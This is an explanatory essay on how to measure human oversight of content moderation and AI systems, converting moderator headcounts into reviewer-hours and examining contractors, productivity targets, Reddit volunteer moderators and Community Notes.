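# Measuring how much human oversight content moderation and AI systems receive

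## What oversight capacity is, and why a headcount does not give it

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pictures, videos and comments stay on an online platform. Software does a large part of it and people do the rest. People also oversee companies' AI systems, for instance by approving an action a system proposes before it goes ahead. In both settings, someone outside the company, such as a regulator, journalist or customer, will eventually ask how much human oversight there is, and the company tends to answer with a number of staff.

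*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University report, gives the number of moderators as 15,000 for Facebook and Instagram, about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products, and about 1,500 for Twitter (now X). Barrett thought all three workforces were far too small. The largest platforms now publish newer figures under European law, but Barrett's figures are still a good place to start because we can trace roughly what went into them.

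Google's figure of 10,000 matches a goal that Wojcicki, then chief executive of YouTube, announced in 2017 in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, which was to have over 10,000 people "across Google working to address content that might violate our policies". Gizmodo objected that these people need not be moderators, or even paid staff. Fortune (2019) reported that Twitter's 1,500 were a mix of employees and contractors at nine hubs, and Vice called Facebook's 15,000 only "somewhat equivalent" to them. Most of those 15,000 worked for outside contractors, though Facebook would not tell Barrett what share. Facebook's figures are also easy to confuse, since Facebook (2018) counted about 30,000 people working on safety, of whom about 15,000 reviewed content.

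Even if all three figures were exact, a reader could not tell from them how many of these people were working at a given moment, how many posts they reviewed, in which languages, or how often they were right.

### How people oversee platforms and AI systems

A moderator's work usually starts with a user's report. Silver (2018), then Facebook's vice president of operations, described the company's process in *Hard Questions*. Software routes each reported post to a team according to its language or the type of violation. A reviewer works through a queue of these posts one by one, sometimes with the surrounding comments for context, and decides whether each stays up. Reviewers can pass hard cases to specialists, and auditors recheck a sample of decisions every week. A user who disagrees with a decision may be able to appeal, which can send the post back for another review.

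Software also finds posts that nobody has reported. According to *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020), by 2020 Facebook's systems removed some posts when a violation was nearly certain, and grouped identical reports so that people did not review the same thing repeatedly. The systems ranked the remaining posts by how fast they were spreading, how severe the harm was and how likely they were to break the rules. King and Gotimer expected reviewers to see fewer reports of milder violations on posts with small audiences, and to spend more time on appeals and on checking the automation.

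The length of a review queue is partly the company's own choice. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, guidance from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), notes that a platform can change the number of automatically flagged items by moving the threshold for review. A team that clears its queue every evening may therefore have plenty of capacity, or it may have a high threshold.

Oversight of AI systems works in much the same way, but the material to review is different. Much of it concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using software tools. A company can require an agent to ask before certain actions, such as paying an invoice or deleting files, and have a person approve or refuse each request. It can let the agent run while monitoring software flags suspicious activity, and have a person read the flagged records. Or it can have someone stand by with a way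 to halt the system. That person may have nothing to review for hours, so this kind of oversight depends on whether they are awake, watching and able to step in quickly.

### Capacity, and what people mistake for it

*Headcount* is the number of people a company employs or engages for oversight, whatever hours they work. *Workload* is the items, alerts or requests that call for human review in a given period. *Oversight capacity* is the amount of competent human checking that people can do in that period, in time to matter. *Coverage* is the share of harmful or faulty items that reach a human reviewer. (Moderation teams sometimes use that last word for the hours of the day a team has to staff, which is a different thing.)

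Two cases show why the definition of capacity includes both competence and time. In Myanmar, Facebook had 23 million users by 2020. Barrett writes that during the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya minority there, no more than a few of Facebook's thousands of moderators worldwide spoke Burmese. He also recounts a 2017 live stream from Thailand in which a man killed his baby daughter. Taking it down was the right decision, but by then it had been up for about 24 hours and drawn roughly 370,000 views, so the removal came far too late to protect those viewers.

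People who plan moderation teams seem to know this. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* tells them to consider how quickly each item needs an answer, how many items will come in, how long an average review takes, and whether someone has to be on duty around the clock. The headcount is the result of that calculation. An outsider who has only the headcount has to work backwards without most of the inputs.

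Effort, cost and outcome are also easy to confuse with capacity. Effort is the number of reviewer-hours people spent, where a reviewer-hour is one hour of reviewing, excluding breaks, training and leave. Effort can fall below capacity when too little work comes in to keep reviewers busy. Cost is the money spent, and the same sum can buy very different amounts of reviewer time. Barrett mentions a moderator in Tampa earning about $16 an hour and starting salaries in Hyderabad of about $3,300 a year. Assuming 2,000 paid hours a year, one salary in Tampa would cover nearly ten in Hyderabad (calculated from his figures, counting only pay).

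Outcome is what happens to users. The closest measure of it is probably prevalence, the rate of violations in a random sample of everything on the platform, which TSPA rates as powerful but expensive to produce. Prevalence can fall without any change in human capacity, because the software improved or a troublesome group of users left. Counts of removed posts, which are cheap to produce and popular in public reporting, are an even worse guide because they also rise when people post more rule-breaking content.

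### The trouble with moderators per user

People often make a headcount look more informative by dividing the number of users by it. Barrett did this for Facebook, which in 2013 had more than a billion users and about 1,000 moderators, or roughly one moderator per million users. By 2016 it had one for every 377,777 users, and by 2020 one for every 160,000. The press also likes this comparison. Wood (2020) titled an interview with Barrett *Can 15,000 moderate the content of 2 billion?*

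But users are not the work. Somebody who only reads makes almost none for moderators, while a spammer can make a great deal before lunch. Imagine two platforms with the same number of users and moderators, and let everything else vary a little. (The numbers are invented. Both platforms send 1% of posts to human review, and reviewers on both work at the same speed.)

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
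| Users | 100 million | 100 million |
| Moderators | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users per moderator | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviewer-hours per moderator per day, averaged over the year | 4 | 2 |
| Reviews per reviewer-hour | 50 | 50 |
| Reviewers per item | 1 | 2 |
| Posts per day | 25 million | 100 million |
| Items that call for review per day | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Items reviewed per day | 200,000 | 50,000 |
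| Share of the workload reviewed | 80% | 5% |

The number of items reviewed equals the number of moderators times the hours each works times the reviews each completes per hour, divided by the number of reviewers per item. Platform B's moderators work half the hours of Platform A's, review each item twice, and face four times the workload. Each difference is plausible, and together they produce a sixteenfold difference in capacity relative to workload that the ratio does not show.

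This doesn't prove that B is the worse platform. Two reviewers may catch mistakes that one would miss, and a small share of the workload can contain a large share of the harm if someone picks it well. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied one full day of Twitter from September 2022 in eight languages. When software ranked the tweets by how hateful they looked, reading the top 3.2% would have covered about half of the hateful ones. The ratio of moderators to users doesn't show how many reviewers check each item or how much of the harm they cover.

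In the same study, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review from the top. The share that people could review depended on five factors: the number of moderators, their hours, their speed, the daily volume of tweets and the number of reviewers per tweet. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent a large part of users' exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, because of differences in volume and in how well the software worked. The simulation assumed slow and careful review (three people per tweet, 100 tweets an hour each), so the absolute numbers are probably too high, and the gap between the languages is more informative.

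Tonneau and colleagues also had to estimate how many of Twitter's moderators worked on hate speech. They took 31% of the published total, because 31% of manual decisions in 2024 concerned hate speech. Anyone who uses a headcount to study a particular kind of harm will need to make a similar guess.

### From people employed to effective checks

Between a person on the payroll and a check that prevents harm there are six steps, and each can shrink the result:

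1. The people employed supply reviewer-hours only for the time they actually spend reviewing, which is why part-time work, leave, training and breaks matter.
2. Those hours turn into reviews at a rate that depends on the material and on how long a reviewer may look at it.
3. If several people review the same item, the number of items is smaller than the number of reviews.
4. How much of the harm is among the reviewed items depends on how well users' reports and software select the cases.
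5. A reviewer who sees a harmful item has to recognise it, which takes knowledge of the language, training and enough time.
6. A reviewer who has recognised the harm needs the power to remove the post or stop the AI system before the damage happens.

The steps roughly multiply, so a very low value at any one of them makes the result very low, however high the others are. Raising one can also lower another. Barrett interviewed Valera Zaicev, who moderated Facebook posts from the former Soviet republics for a contractor in Dublin. At first his managers expected 60 to 80 items a day. After a move to another building, the target rose to 350, and he says the quality of decisions fell. Christopher Gray, who worked for the same contractor on a pornography queue, said his load was 600 to 800 items a shift. Facebook denies that its contractors enforce quotas, and Silver wrote that reviewers had no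 set number of posts to review, so the status of these targets is in dispute.

Barrett puts Facebook's workload at more than three million items a day, a figure he derived from a 2017 letter by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Looking once at each of three million items would require 3,750 to 5,000 people on shift every day at Gray's pace, or 37,500 to 50,000 at Zaicev's original pace. These numbers are arithmetic on Barrett's figures, and neither pace would suit the whole queue because the two men handled very different material. A workforce of 15,000 would be more than enough at Gray's pace but far too small at Zaicev's. The calculation also leaves out accuracy, and Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case out of ten.

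The steps also help assess proposals to hire. Barrett wanted Facebook to double its moderators to 30,000, so that they could take more time over difficult decisions, rotate away from the worst material and get proper counselling. These are good reasons, but if everyone takes twice as long over each item, 30,000 people will review only as many items as 15,000 did before. The gain would then have to come from more accurate decisions and better health among moderators.

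### What a headcount is still good for

A headcount can show a large change within one company, as long as the definition stays the same. Silver reported that Facebook had 7,500 reviewers in July 2018. According to a December update to the same page, the safety and security teams had over 30,000 people, about half of them reviewers. Both versions described the reviewers in the same words, as a mix of full-time employees, contractors and partner companies. The number of reviewers had roughly doubled, so average hours per person would have had to fall by about half to cancel out the increase, which is hard to believe. Total reviewing time almost certainly rose, though nobody outside the company could tell by how much or how it affected users.

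The definition sometimes changes. In January 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, wrote that its partner companies employed over 15,000 reviewers, and separately mentioned its own employees who reviewed content alongside other duties. The number looks the same as in 2018 but covers a different group of people. Google's figures have a similar problem. *Information and content you can trust* gives a figure of about 20,000 reviewers "in a variety of roles" across Google's products, but we can't assume that this is double the 10,000 in Wojcicki's announcement.

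A headcount is the right measure for some questions. The psychological harm of moderation falls on individuals, so anyone budgeting for their care has to count them. In 2020, for example, Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement that covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States.

Breaking the total down by language makes it more useful too. Article One, a consultancy that Facebook had commissioned, recommended that the company publish such figures. A Facebook spokeswoman told Barrett that counting the moderators for a country would give a "wholly inaccurate" picture, since engineers, policy staff and others also work on it. Her objection is reasonable when the count is large, because a large count doesn't show whether oversight is adequate. But a very small count is stronger evidence of a shortage, since no plausible assumption about hours or speed would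 have made a few Burmese speakers enough for Myanmar.

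## Hours worked by employees and contractors

A count of moderators, even an exact one for a single language, is a count of people, and people sleep, take holidays and go on training courses. To turn a headcount into reviewer-hours we need two more units, which are easy to mix up:

- A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is a unit equal to one full-time worker, so two half-time workers count as one. It measures paid time, which still includes leave and training.
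- A *position* is a seat that someone has to occupy on every day or every shift, Sundays and Christmas included.

Multiplication gets us from headcount to reviewer-hours:

reviewer-hours per year = headcount × FTE per person × days spent reviewing per full-time worker × hours of reviewing per day

A year has about 261 weekdays. If a full-time moderator takes 26 of them off for annual leave, public holidays and sickness, 235 eight-hour days remain, or 1,880 hours. Staffing one seat for eight hours every day of the year takes 2,920 hours (365 × 8), or about 1.55 employees. Staffing it round the clock takes 8,760 hours, or about 4.7 employees.

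These employees are at work for 1,880 hours, but they don't review for all of them. The table below also subtracts ten days of training a year, and then an hour and a half a day for breaks, wellbeing time and team meetings. (Both allowances are assumptions, and a real company's could be quite different.)

| What remains of a full-time year | Hours | Employees per seat, 8 hours every day | Employees per seat, round the clock |
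|---|---|---|---|
| Paid time, 261 days | 2,088 | 1.40 | 4.2 |
| After leave, holidays and sickness, 235 days | 1,880 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| After training, 225 days | 1,800 | 1.62 | 4.9 |
| After breaks, wellbeing time and meetings, 6.5 hours a day | 1,460 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

On these assumptions, a platform gets 70 reviewer-hours for every 100 hours it pays for. Spread over 365 days, 1,460 hours averages four hours a day, the value for Platform A in the earlier table. Platform B's two hours a day would fit a workforce of half-time workers.

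If all 15,000 reviewers Facebook counted in 2018 had worked full time on this schedule, about 2,500 would have been reviewing at an average moment. The number at a given moment can be far from that average. For *The People Behind the Screens*, UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than forty, in six countries. One moderator interviewed in Portugal described an evening shift with much more content and fewer moderators than the morning shift. Some of this moderator's colleagues handled three or four times as much as others, and when the moderator complained, they were told that the good workers were on the evening shift for that reason.

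Measures to protect moderators' wellbeing take up little capacity, except for limits on exposure to the most disturbing material. UNI Global Union asks for at least one individual counselling session of 45 minutes a month, which adds up to nine hours a year, or 0.6% of the 1,460 hours. It also proposes that nobody should spend more than one hour a day, and five hours a week, on the most disturbing material. One person would then supply about 235 hours a year to that queue, and a seat there for eight hours every day would need more than twelve people in rotation. They could review milder posts for the rest of the day, so the platform wouldn't have to hire twelve times as many moderators. But they would all need to be able to judge the disturbing material in the same language, and a team for a small language may not have that many people.

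### Weekends in a published estimate

Tonneau and colleagues had to make this kind of conversion when they estimated the cost of moderating hate speech on Twitter. They set a position at 2,920 hours a year because people post every day. They report moderator numbers as positions and explain that the number of employees would be higher because of weekends, vacation and sick leave. They estimate that with about 15 days of leave per employee, a position yields about 2,750 productive hours, which means roughly 6% more people.

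The 6% allows for leave but not for weekends. It assumes that a moderator works every Saturday and Sunday of the year apart from about three weeks of holiday. (Fifteen eight-hour days of leave would leave 2,800 working hours and add about 4%, not 6%.) With two days off a week and the 235 working days used above, the extra headcount is 55%. The roughly 1,000 moderators who made a large difference for German in the simulation would therefore be about 1,550 people.

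Accounting for days off changes the study's cost estimates much less than its headcount. Tonneau and colleagues multiply hours by an hourly wage, and hourly workers aren't paid for weekends they don't work, so only paid leave adds to the cost. Fifteen paid days off on top of 1,880 hours worked add 6.4%, so 6% is about right as a correction to wages but far too small as a correction to the number of people.

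Weekends also affect the study's estimate of how much Twitter's actual staff could review. The study takes a published number of moderators and assumes each works eight hours every day. If that number counts people, every hundred full-time moderators could cover only about 64 eight-hour shifts a day on average. On this point the study probably overstates what Twitter's moderators could review, which strengthens its conclusion that Twitter had too few of them.

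The earlier calculation from Barrett's figures estimated how many employees Facebook would need to review three million items a day. The same correction raises that estimate to between 5,800 and 7,800 employees at the faster pace and between 58,000 and 78,000 at the slower one.

The correct factor here is 1.55 employees per seat, not 2.0, because both paces are measured in items per shift, and a shift already includes breaks.

 

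A review rate calculated from paid hours already accounts for breaks, so it should be multiplied by paid hours. Multiplying it by hours spent reviewing would subtract the breaks twice. Tonneau and colleagues divide 600 to 800 items a day by eight hours and get 75 to 100 an hour. If the moderator reviews for only six and a half of those hours, the rate is 92 to 123 items per hour of actual reviewing.

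### What one contractor counts for

So far we have treated every moderator as a full-time employee with one job, but many work for outsourcing firms such as Accenture, Concentrix, Telus Digital and Teleperformance. We count moderators as external if their employer is outside the platform's corporate group. According to UNI Global Union, the contractor employs these moderators, but the platform still largely decides their training, review policies, software and performance metrics.

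A dedicated team, whose members work only on one client's queues, is the simplest arrangement to count. Their hours can be calculated the same way as employees' hours while the contract lasts. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that in April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama gave notice to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of whom worked on a large contract that Meta had ended. The contract covered data annotation as well as content, so we can't subtract 1,108 from Meta's moderator count, but the layoffs show how quickly a dedicated team can disappear.

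Other contractors share their staff among clients or tasks. Concentrix has about 450,000 workers and Teleperformance about 490,000, but moderation is only one of the services they sell, so their total headcounts don't show how much moderation they do. Even moderators may spend part of their time on other work. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that moderators in Kenya later labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT's safety screening. Such labelling may improve the software that moderates future posts, but workers aren't checking posts on the platform while they do it.

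The way work is assigned also affects how easily it can be attributed to a client. According to *Engineered precarities* (2026), published by the German development agency GIZ, some digital workers receive projects while others process queues of tasks. A project is tied to a named client, but a manager could in principle move someone working on queues from one client to another mid-shift, and only a record of hours would show which client they had been reviewing for.

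A platform's payment records give it a better measure of review capacity than the headcount it publishes. If it pays by the hour, the contractor's invoice should already include something close to the number of reviewer-hours. A platform that pays by the item has a record of how many reviews it bought, and the contractor or freelancer earns the same amount however long those reviews take.

Moderators are often paid partly for their time and partly for their output. In UNI Global Union's interviews, many said that up to half of their income came from productivity bonuses. *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025), which draws on conversations with around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries, puts the bonuses at up to a quarter of total pay. The difference may be due to which countries each source covered. Because wages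 are low, even bonuses worth a quarter of total pay give moderators a strong reason to skip breaks.

Some moderators skip breaks, and some told UNI Global Union that they also stayed beyond their scheduled hours, watched videos at double or triple speed, or followed two streams of content at once. Each still counts as one full-time worker. Two moderators could switch off the most disturbing content, but when they did, they received few or no tasks, and their employer treated them as inactive and didn't pay them for that time. They remained in the headcount while supplying almost no reviewer-hours.

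Wellbeing time is just as hard to determine from a schedule. TikTok moderators at Telus in Turkey told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they had to use their wellness breaks to see the in-house psychologist. Telus says its wellness breaks are unlimited.

Turnover also reduces productive hours, because every newcomer has to learn the rules. Suppose training lasts four weeks and the newcomer then works at half speed for eight. Each replacement therefore means losing eight weeks of full-speed work, out of the about 47 weeks a person works in a year. The team loses about 9% of its output if half its members leave every year, and 17% if all of them do. A contractor can reduce this loss by shortening the training, but its moderators then make worse decisions.

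Each person in the next table adds one to a headcount. (The schedules are invented. The first row is the full-time year from the earlier table, and hours at half speed count as half.)

| The contractor's situation | Reviewer-hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Works full time on one platform's queues | 1,460 | 1.0 |
| Works ten-hour days with one hour of breaks, 250 days a year | 2,250 | 1.5 |
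| Divides a full-time job equally between two clients | 730 | 0.5 |
| Holds a seat that changes hands twice a year | 940 | 0.6 |
| Logs in for 15 hours a week, 45 weeks a year, and earns by the item | 675 | 0.5 |

The second row is more realistic than it looks, since Abdelkadir and colleagues describe African moderators who review disturbing content for eight to ten hours a day. I would still be wary of counting one of these moderators as 1.5 reviewers.

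 The ninth hour of violent video probably produces worse decisions than the second, and capacity counts only competent checks.

### Productivity targets and the seconds per item

How much review an hour of work provides depends heavily on the reviewer's target. *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) studied this in India through in-depth interviews with 16 commercial moderators and observation of moderators at work over a shared screen. According to *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland press release about the study, the moderators handled posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, and routinely received around 1,500 items for an eight-hour shift.

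A moderator who reviews 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift without a break has 19.2 seconds for each. With six and a half hours of reviewing, that falls to 15.6 seconds. Both figures are within the 15 to 20 seconds given in the release. This is about twice the pace that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for short tweets, and the moderators in India also had to follow long internal guidelines and keep their accuracy at 95% or more. At exactly 95%, a moderator who reviews all 1,500 items makes 75 wrong decisions per shift.

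The moderators coped by choosing which work to do. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes one who moderated audio for an Indian platform. She could end a live stream or remove a post in two steps, but reducing a post's visibility took four, so she skipped the items that called for the longer procedure. As a result, posts such as impersonations often stayed fully visible until someone else dealt with them. Another moderator was told to make sure that no word highlighted by the software remained on a profile, and she removed the words without looking at the context.

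Moderators can meet a target for the number of reviews sooner by picking quick items. In a hypothetical queue, nine in ten items take 12 seconds to review and the tenth takes 80. A moderator who reviews 1,500 items in order needs 7.8 hours, while one who picks only quick items needs five. Both meet a target of 1,500, but the second leaves the hard items unreviewed, and those may well be the only ones for which the platform needed a person.

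Sixteen interviews are enough to show that this happens and how it works, but not how common it is. A target of 1,500 is also not typical. Targets varied a great deal by company and team among the people who spoke to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Many thought their targets were attainable, others thought them unsustainable, and several had lost their jobs for missing them. Targets also change over time. A moderator in Tunisia told UNI Global Union that the daily number of videos had more than doubled in a year. If capacity were measured by videos reviewed, it would appear to have doubled even if no one had been hired. That measure doesn't show whether such fast decisions are good, but time per decision is one sign of their quality.

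### Whether platforms should employ moderators themselves

People have argued about Barrett's 2020 report, subtitled *A Call to End Outsourcing*, since it came out. Critics of outsourcing say it lets a platform control the work without being accountable for the workers. UNI Global Union writes that in several cases where moderators raised concerns or tried to organise, the response included threats to move the contract to another country. Facebook moderators in Kenya took legal action against Meta after losing their jobs, and Meta then moved its African moderation to Ghana, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found a base wage there of £65 a month. Meta replied that its contractors have to pay moderators fairly. Such a move also reduces moderation capacity for a while, because the new team has to learn what the old one knew.

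The evidence on working conditions is extensive, but little of it compares contractors with direct employees. Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on Meta's or TikTok's content. On a standard questionnaire, 55% showed severe or moderate-to-severe psychological distress, and average distress was higher than among moderators in other regions. The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups and included no current Meta moderators, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. The study also compares regions rather than employers. Abdelkadir and colleagues also cite a survey by Spence and DeMarco at an Asian contractor, where 60.6% of moderators said the wellness service made them feel valued or heard. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism made the most direct comparison, finding that the workers who had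 good mental health support whenever they needed it were generally direct employees in Britain and the United States.

Critics concerned about quality can cite the study from India, which links rushed decisions to insecure jobs and strict targets. Their point seems right to me, though limited.

A direct employee with a target of 1,500 items a day would have the same 19 seconds for each as a contractor with that target. Bringing moderators in-house improves decisions only if the platform also lowers the targets or keeps people long enough for them to become good at the work.

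Companies say they outsource moderation to cover different languages and time zones and to handle sudden surges of work. Even critics give the first two reasons some support. UNI Global Union says that migrant moderators bring essential language skills and cultural knowledge, and Abdelkadir and colleagues list strong English, convenient time zones and low labour costs among the reasons the industry grew in Africa. Sama hired people from across sub-Saharan Africa and brought them together in Kenya, which is easier than opening an office in every country. These are good reasons to have moderators in Nairobi but weaker reasons to employ them through a contractor, since a platform could open its own office there and pay similar wages.

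Surges in volume are a better argument for using contractors. If a queue doubles for two weeks after a terrorist attack, a platform with only its own staff must either fall behind or keep spare reviewers all year. A contractor with many clients can lend it reviewers for those two weeks, but only if the contractor shares staff between clients and enough of them know the language and the platform's rules. A contractor's team that works for only one platform has no more spare capacity than an in-house team, and shared staff count for less than one reviewer each in an ordinary week. Surges are therefore a reason to keep a trained reserve at a contractor, but they have little bearing on who should employ the everyday reviewers.

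In 2024 TikTok told staff in an email that it would "enhance" its collaboration with outside partners, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). The Independent reported that in August 2025 TikTok's owner, ByteDance, announced about 400 redundancies in London and that the work would go to other European offices and third-party providers. Britain's Trades Union Congress objected that "unproven AI" and badly paid contractors overseas were replacing experienced moderators, according to Workplace Journal's *TUC urges TikTok to come clean as MPs investigate AI-driven job cuts* (2025). ByteDance denied that it was giving safety a lower priority, and TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places while investing in AI. A parliamentary committee asked the company whether contractors would take over the responsibilities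 of the staff it cut. It would have been more useful to ask how many hours of review in each language the company had before the change and how many it would have afterwards.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside vendors such as Accenture and more on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). A statement quoted by Social Media Today says Meta will make the change over several years, wherever the new systems consistently do better than its current methods, and that it also wants to strengthen its "internal systems and workforce". An internal workforce can consist largely of engineers, so critics of outsourcing may get fewer outsourced moderators without getting more in-house ones. Some Meta employees review content alongside other duties, and one who spends a day a week on it adds as much to a headcount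 as a full-time contractor who left.

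## Volunteer moderators and unpaid review

Published counts of moderators usually cover people paid by the platform or a contractor, but some large services depend mostly on volunteers. A team of volunteers runs each of Reddit's thousands of communities, called subreddits. They write the community's rules, decide who may take part and remove posts that break the rules. Wikipedia's volunteers write the encyclopedia and check each other's changes.

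Volunteer moderators have no contracts or shifts, so they don't appear in staffing records. Wikipedia does count its active editors, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) puts the number at more than 250,000 a month in 2026. That count includes anyone who edited at least one page in the previous 30 days, so someone who fixed a comma counts as much as someone who undid vandalism every evening. Comparing volunteers with paid staff requires knowing how many hours the volunteers work.

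### Estimating hours from activity logs

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimated how much time volunteer moderators give to Reddit. The data came from moderation logs, which record who took each action, when, and on which post or user. Only a subreddit's own moderators can read its log, so the researchers had to find communities willing to share. They got the logs of 84 subreddits, mostly on niche interests, from a bot that publishes the logs of communities that install it. They also invited 400 randomly chosen subreddits, of which 36 agreed, and their moderators brought in six more. Excluding bots, the data covered over 800,000 actions by more than 900 people in 126 subreddits, over an average of 142 days.

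A log entry shows when an action ended but not when the moderator started on it. Li and colleagues used the time since the same moderator's previous action as the duration if it was 60 seconds or less. If the gap was longer, they assumed the moderator had taken a break and estimated the next action's duration as that moderator's median time for that type of action. They also tried cut-offs of 30, 90 and 120 seconds, and kept 60 because the median gap stabilized at that point.

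Suppose a moderator starts a session and completes four actions, at 30, 50, 95 and 240 seconds. If her median time is 15 seconds, the method counts 15 + 20 + 45 + 15 = 95 seconds of work in the four-minute session. That is about right if she took a break during the long gap before the last action, but it misses more than two minutes of work if she spent that gap reading a long argument before deciding whom to ban.

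The people in the sample moderated for a combined 1,023 minutes a day, or about 17 hours. Moderators can add a badge to a comment to mark it as official, and the researchers could observe this for every moderator on Reddit. To extend their estimate to the whole site, Li and colleagues defined active moderators as those who had posted at least one badged comment between November 2020 and January 2021. The sample had 378 active moderators, and Reddit as a whole had 21,522.

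They then fitted a regression to the 378, predicting the logarithm of a moderator's daily moderating time from public data such as the number of badged comments, the volume of posts in the subreddit and the age of the account. The relationship could vary between subreddits. A moderator with 1% more badged comments spent about 0.8% more time moderating. They applied the model to all 21,522 active moderators and estimated a total of 466 hours a day.

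To value those hours, the researchers looked up the rates of 160 freelancers who offered moderation services on Upwork. The 31 in the United States charged a median of $20 an hour. At that rate, 466 hours a day would cost $3.4 million a year, about 3% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. At the median rate in the Philippines, $6 an hour, the same work would cost $1.0 million. Both figures are estimates of the cost of replacing the logged work. The work could be worth far more to Reddit if communities would fall apart without it.

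The 466 hours are a rough figure. As a check, the researchers weighted their sample to look more like the whole population of active moderators, which gave a range of 359 to 611 hours. The true total of logged time may be higher still. The 378 active moderators in the sample took 97% of its actions, so if they also supplied 97% of the time, they averaged about 2.6 minutes a day each. Spread over 21,522 people, 466 hours is 78 seconds a day each. The sampled moderators were busier than average, with about a third more badged comments, so the model should give a somewhat lower average for the whole population, but half the sample's average is a big reduction.

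If a full-time reviewer works 1,460 hours a year, as in the previous section, 466 hours a day is the work of about 117 full-time reviewers. That is little work for 21,522 active moderators, even as a minimum.

### What logs miss, and what surveys and diaries can add

Li and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because much of the work leaves no entry in the log. A moderator who reads a hundred comments and finds nothing wrong creates no entries. The log also omits answering users' messages, debating cases with other moderators on Discord or Slack, and programming bots. Changing a rule creates only one entry, however long the team spent discussing the wording.

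Logs still show much more than an outsider can see. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, sorted the actions in the same 126 subreddits by how easily an ordinary user could notice them. In half of the subreddits, at least 43% of the human moderators' actions, such as approving a post or banning a user, were practically invisible. Someone who counted removed comments would miss these actions and would also credit people with work done by bots, which took 73% of all logged actions. In one subreddit, a bot removed most new comments, and human moderators then reviewed them and approved the good ones.

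A survey can ask about reading and discussion as well as logged actions. But people are bad at remembering how they spent a typical week, and the most dedicated moderators are probably the most likely to reply. In a time diary, moderators write down what they are doing as they do it. A diary relies less on memory, but keeping one is a chore, so a diary study will usually be short and small. Li and colleagues suggest diaries for the work that logs miss.

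Combining diaries and logs would make sense. A few dozen moderators could keep diaries for two weeks while a researcher collects their logs, and the ratio of diary hours to logged hours could then correct the estimate for everyone else. If the diaries showed three hours of work for every logged hour (an invented ratio), Reddit's total would rise to about 1,400 hours a day, or 350 full-time reviewers. Very active and occasional moderators should have separate corrections, because a team's most active members may also do most of the discussing and programming.

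### Why a thousand moderators can supply less than fifty

Moderators in the Reddit sample averaged 68 seconds a day, but the time varied widely between them. Half logged 10 seconds a day or less. The busiest tenth logged between 3 and 40 minutes each and accounted for 68% of the total time.

The work is just as unequal within teams. Li and colleagues calculated the Gini index for each of the 36 subreddits with at least ten human moderators. The index is 0 if everybody does the same amount and close to 1 if one person does nearly everything. The median was 0.74. On one large news subreddit, a single moderator took 72% of the actions.

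The next table compares 1,000 listed volunteers with 50 full-time employees. (The numbers are invented, except that the busiest tenth of the volunteers supply 68% of the hours, as on Reddit. The employees' four hours are the year-round average from the previous section.)

| Group | People | Time per person per day | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core volunteers | 20 | 3 hours | 60 |
| Regular volunteers | 80 | 15 minutes | 20 |
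| Occasional volunteers | 300 | 7.5 minutes | 37.5 |
| Inactive volunteers | 600 | none | 0 |
| All volunteers | 1,000 | 7 minutes | 117.5 |
| Full-time employees | 50 | 4 hours | 200 |

Volunteers outnumber employees twenty to one but supply about 59% as many hours. If the core volunteers quit, the number of moderators would fall by 2% and volunteer hours would fall by 51%.

The example assumes more work from the volunteers than Li and colleagues measured. At their figure of 68 seconds a day each, 1,000 moderators would supply only 19 hours a day, less than five full-time employees. Even if the logs captured only a tenth of their work, the moderators would supply 189 hours a day, still slightly less than the 50 employees.

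### Community Notes

X and Meta also use volunteers to add context to posts. In X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, users write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context to it, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system in 2025. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that a note on Meta's platforms doesn't reduce a post's reach or lead to a penalty for its author. Unlike a Reddit moderator, who can remove a post alone and immediately, volunteers in these systems need many people to get a note shown, and the post stays up.

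Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain how X's software looks for agreement across viewpoints. The basic model predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A viewpoint is a position on a line, which the model estimates from which raters give similar ratings. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the good ratings and the note's helpfulness value stays low. The value rises when both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't account for those ratings. A note generally needs a value above 0.4 to be published. The model also pulls the value towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a handful of enthusiastic raters won't get it published.

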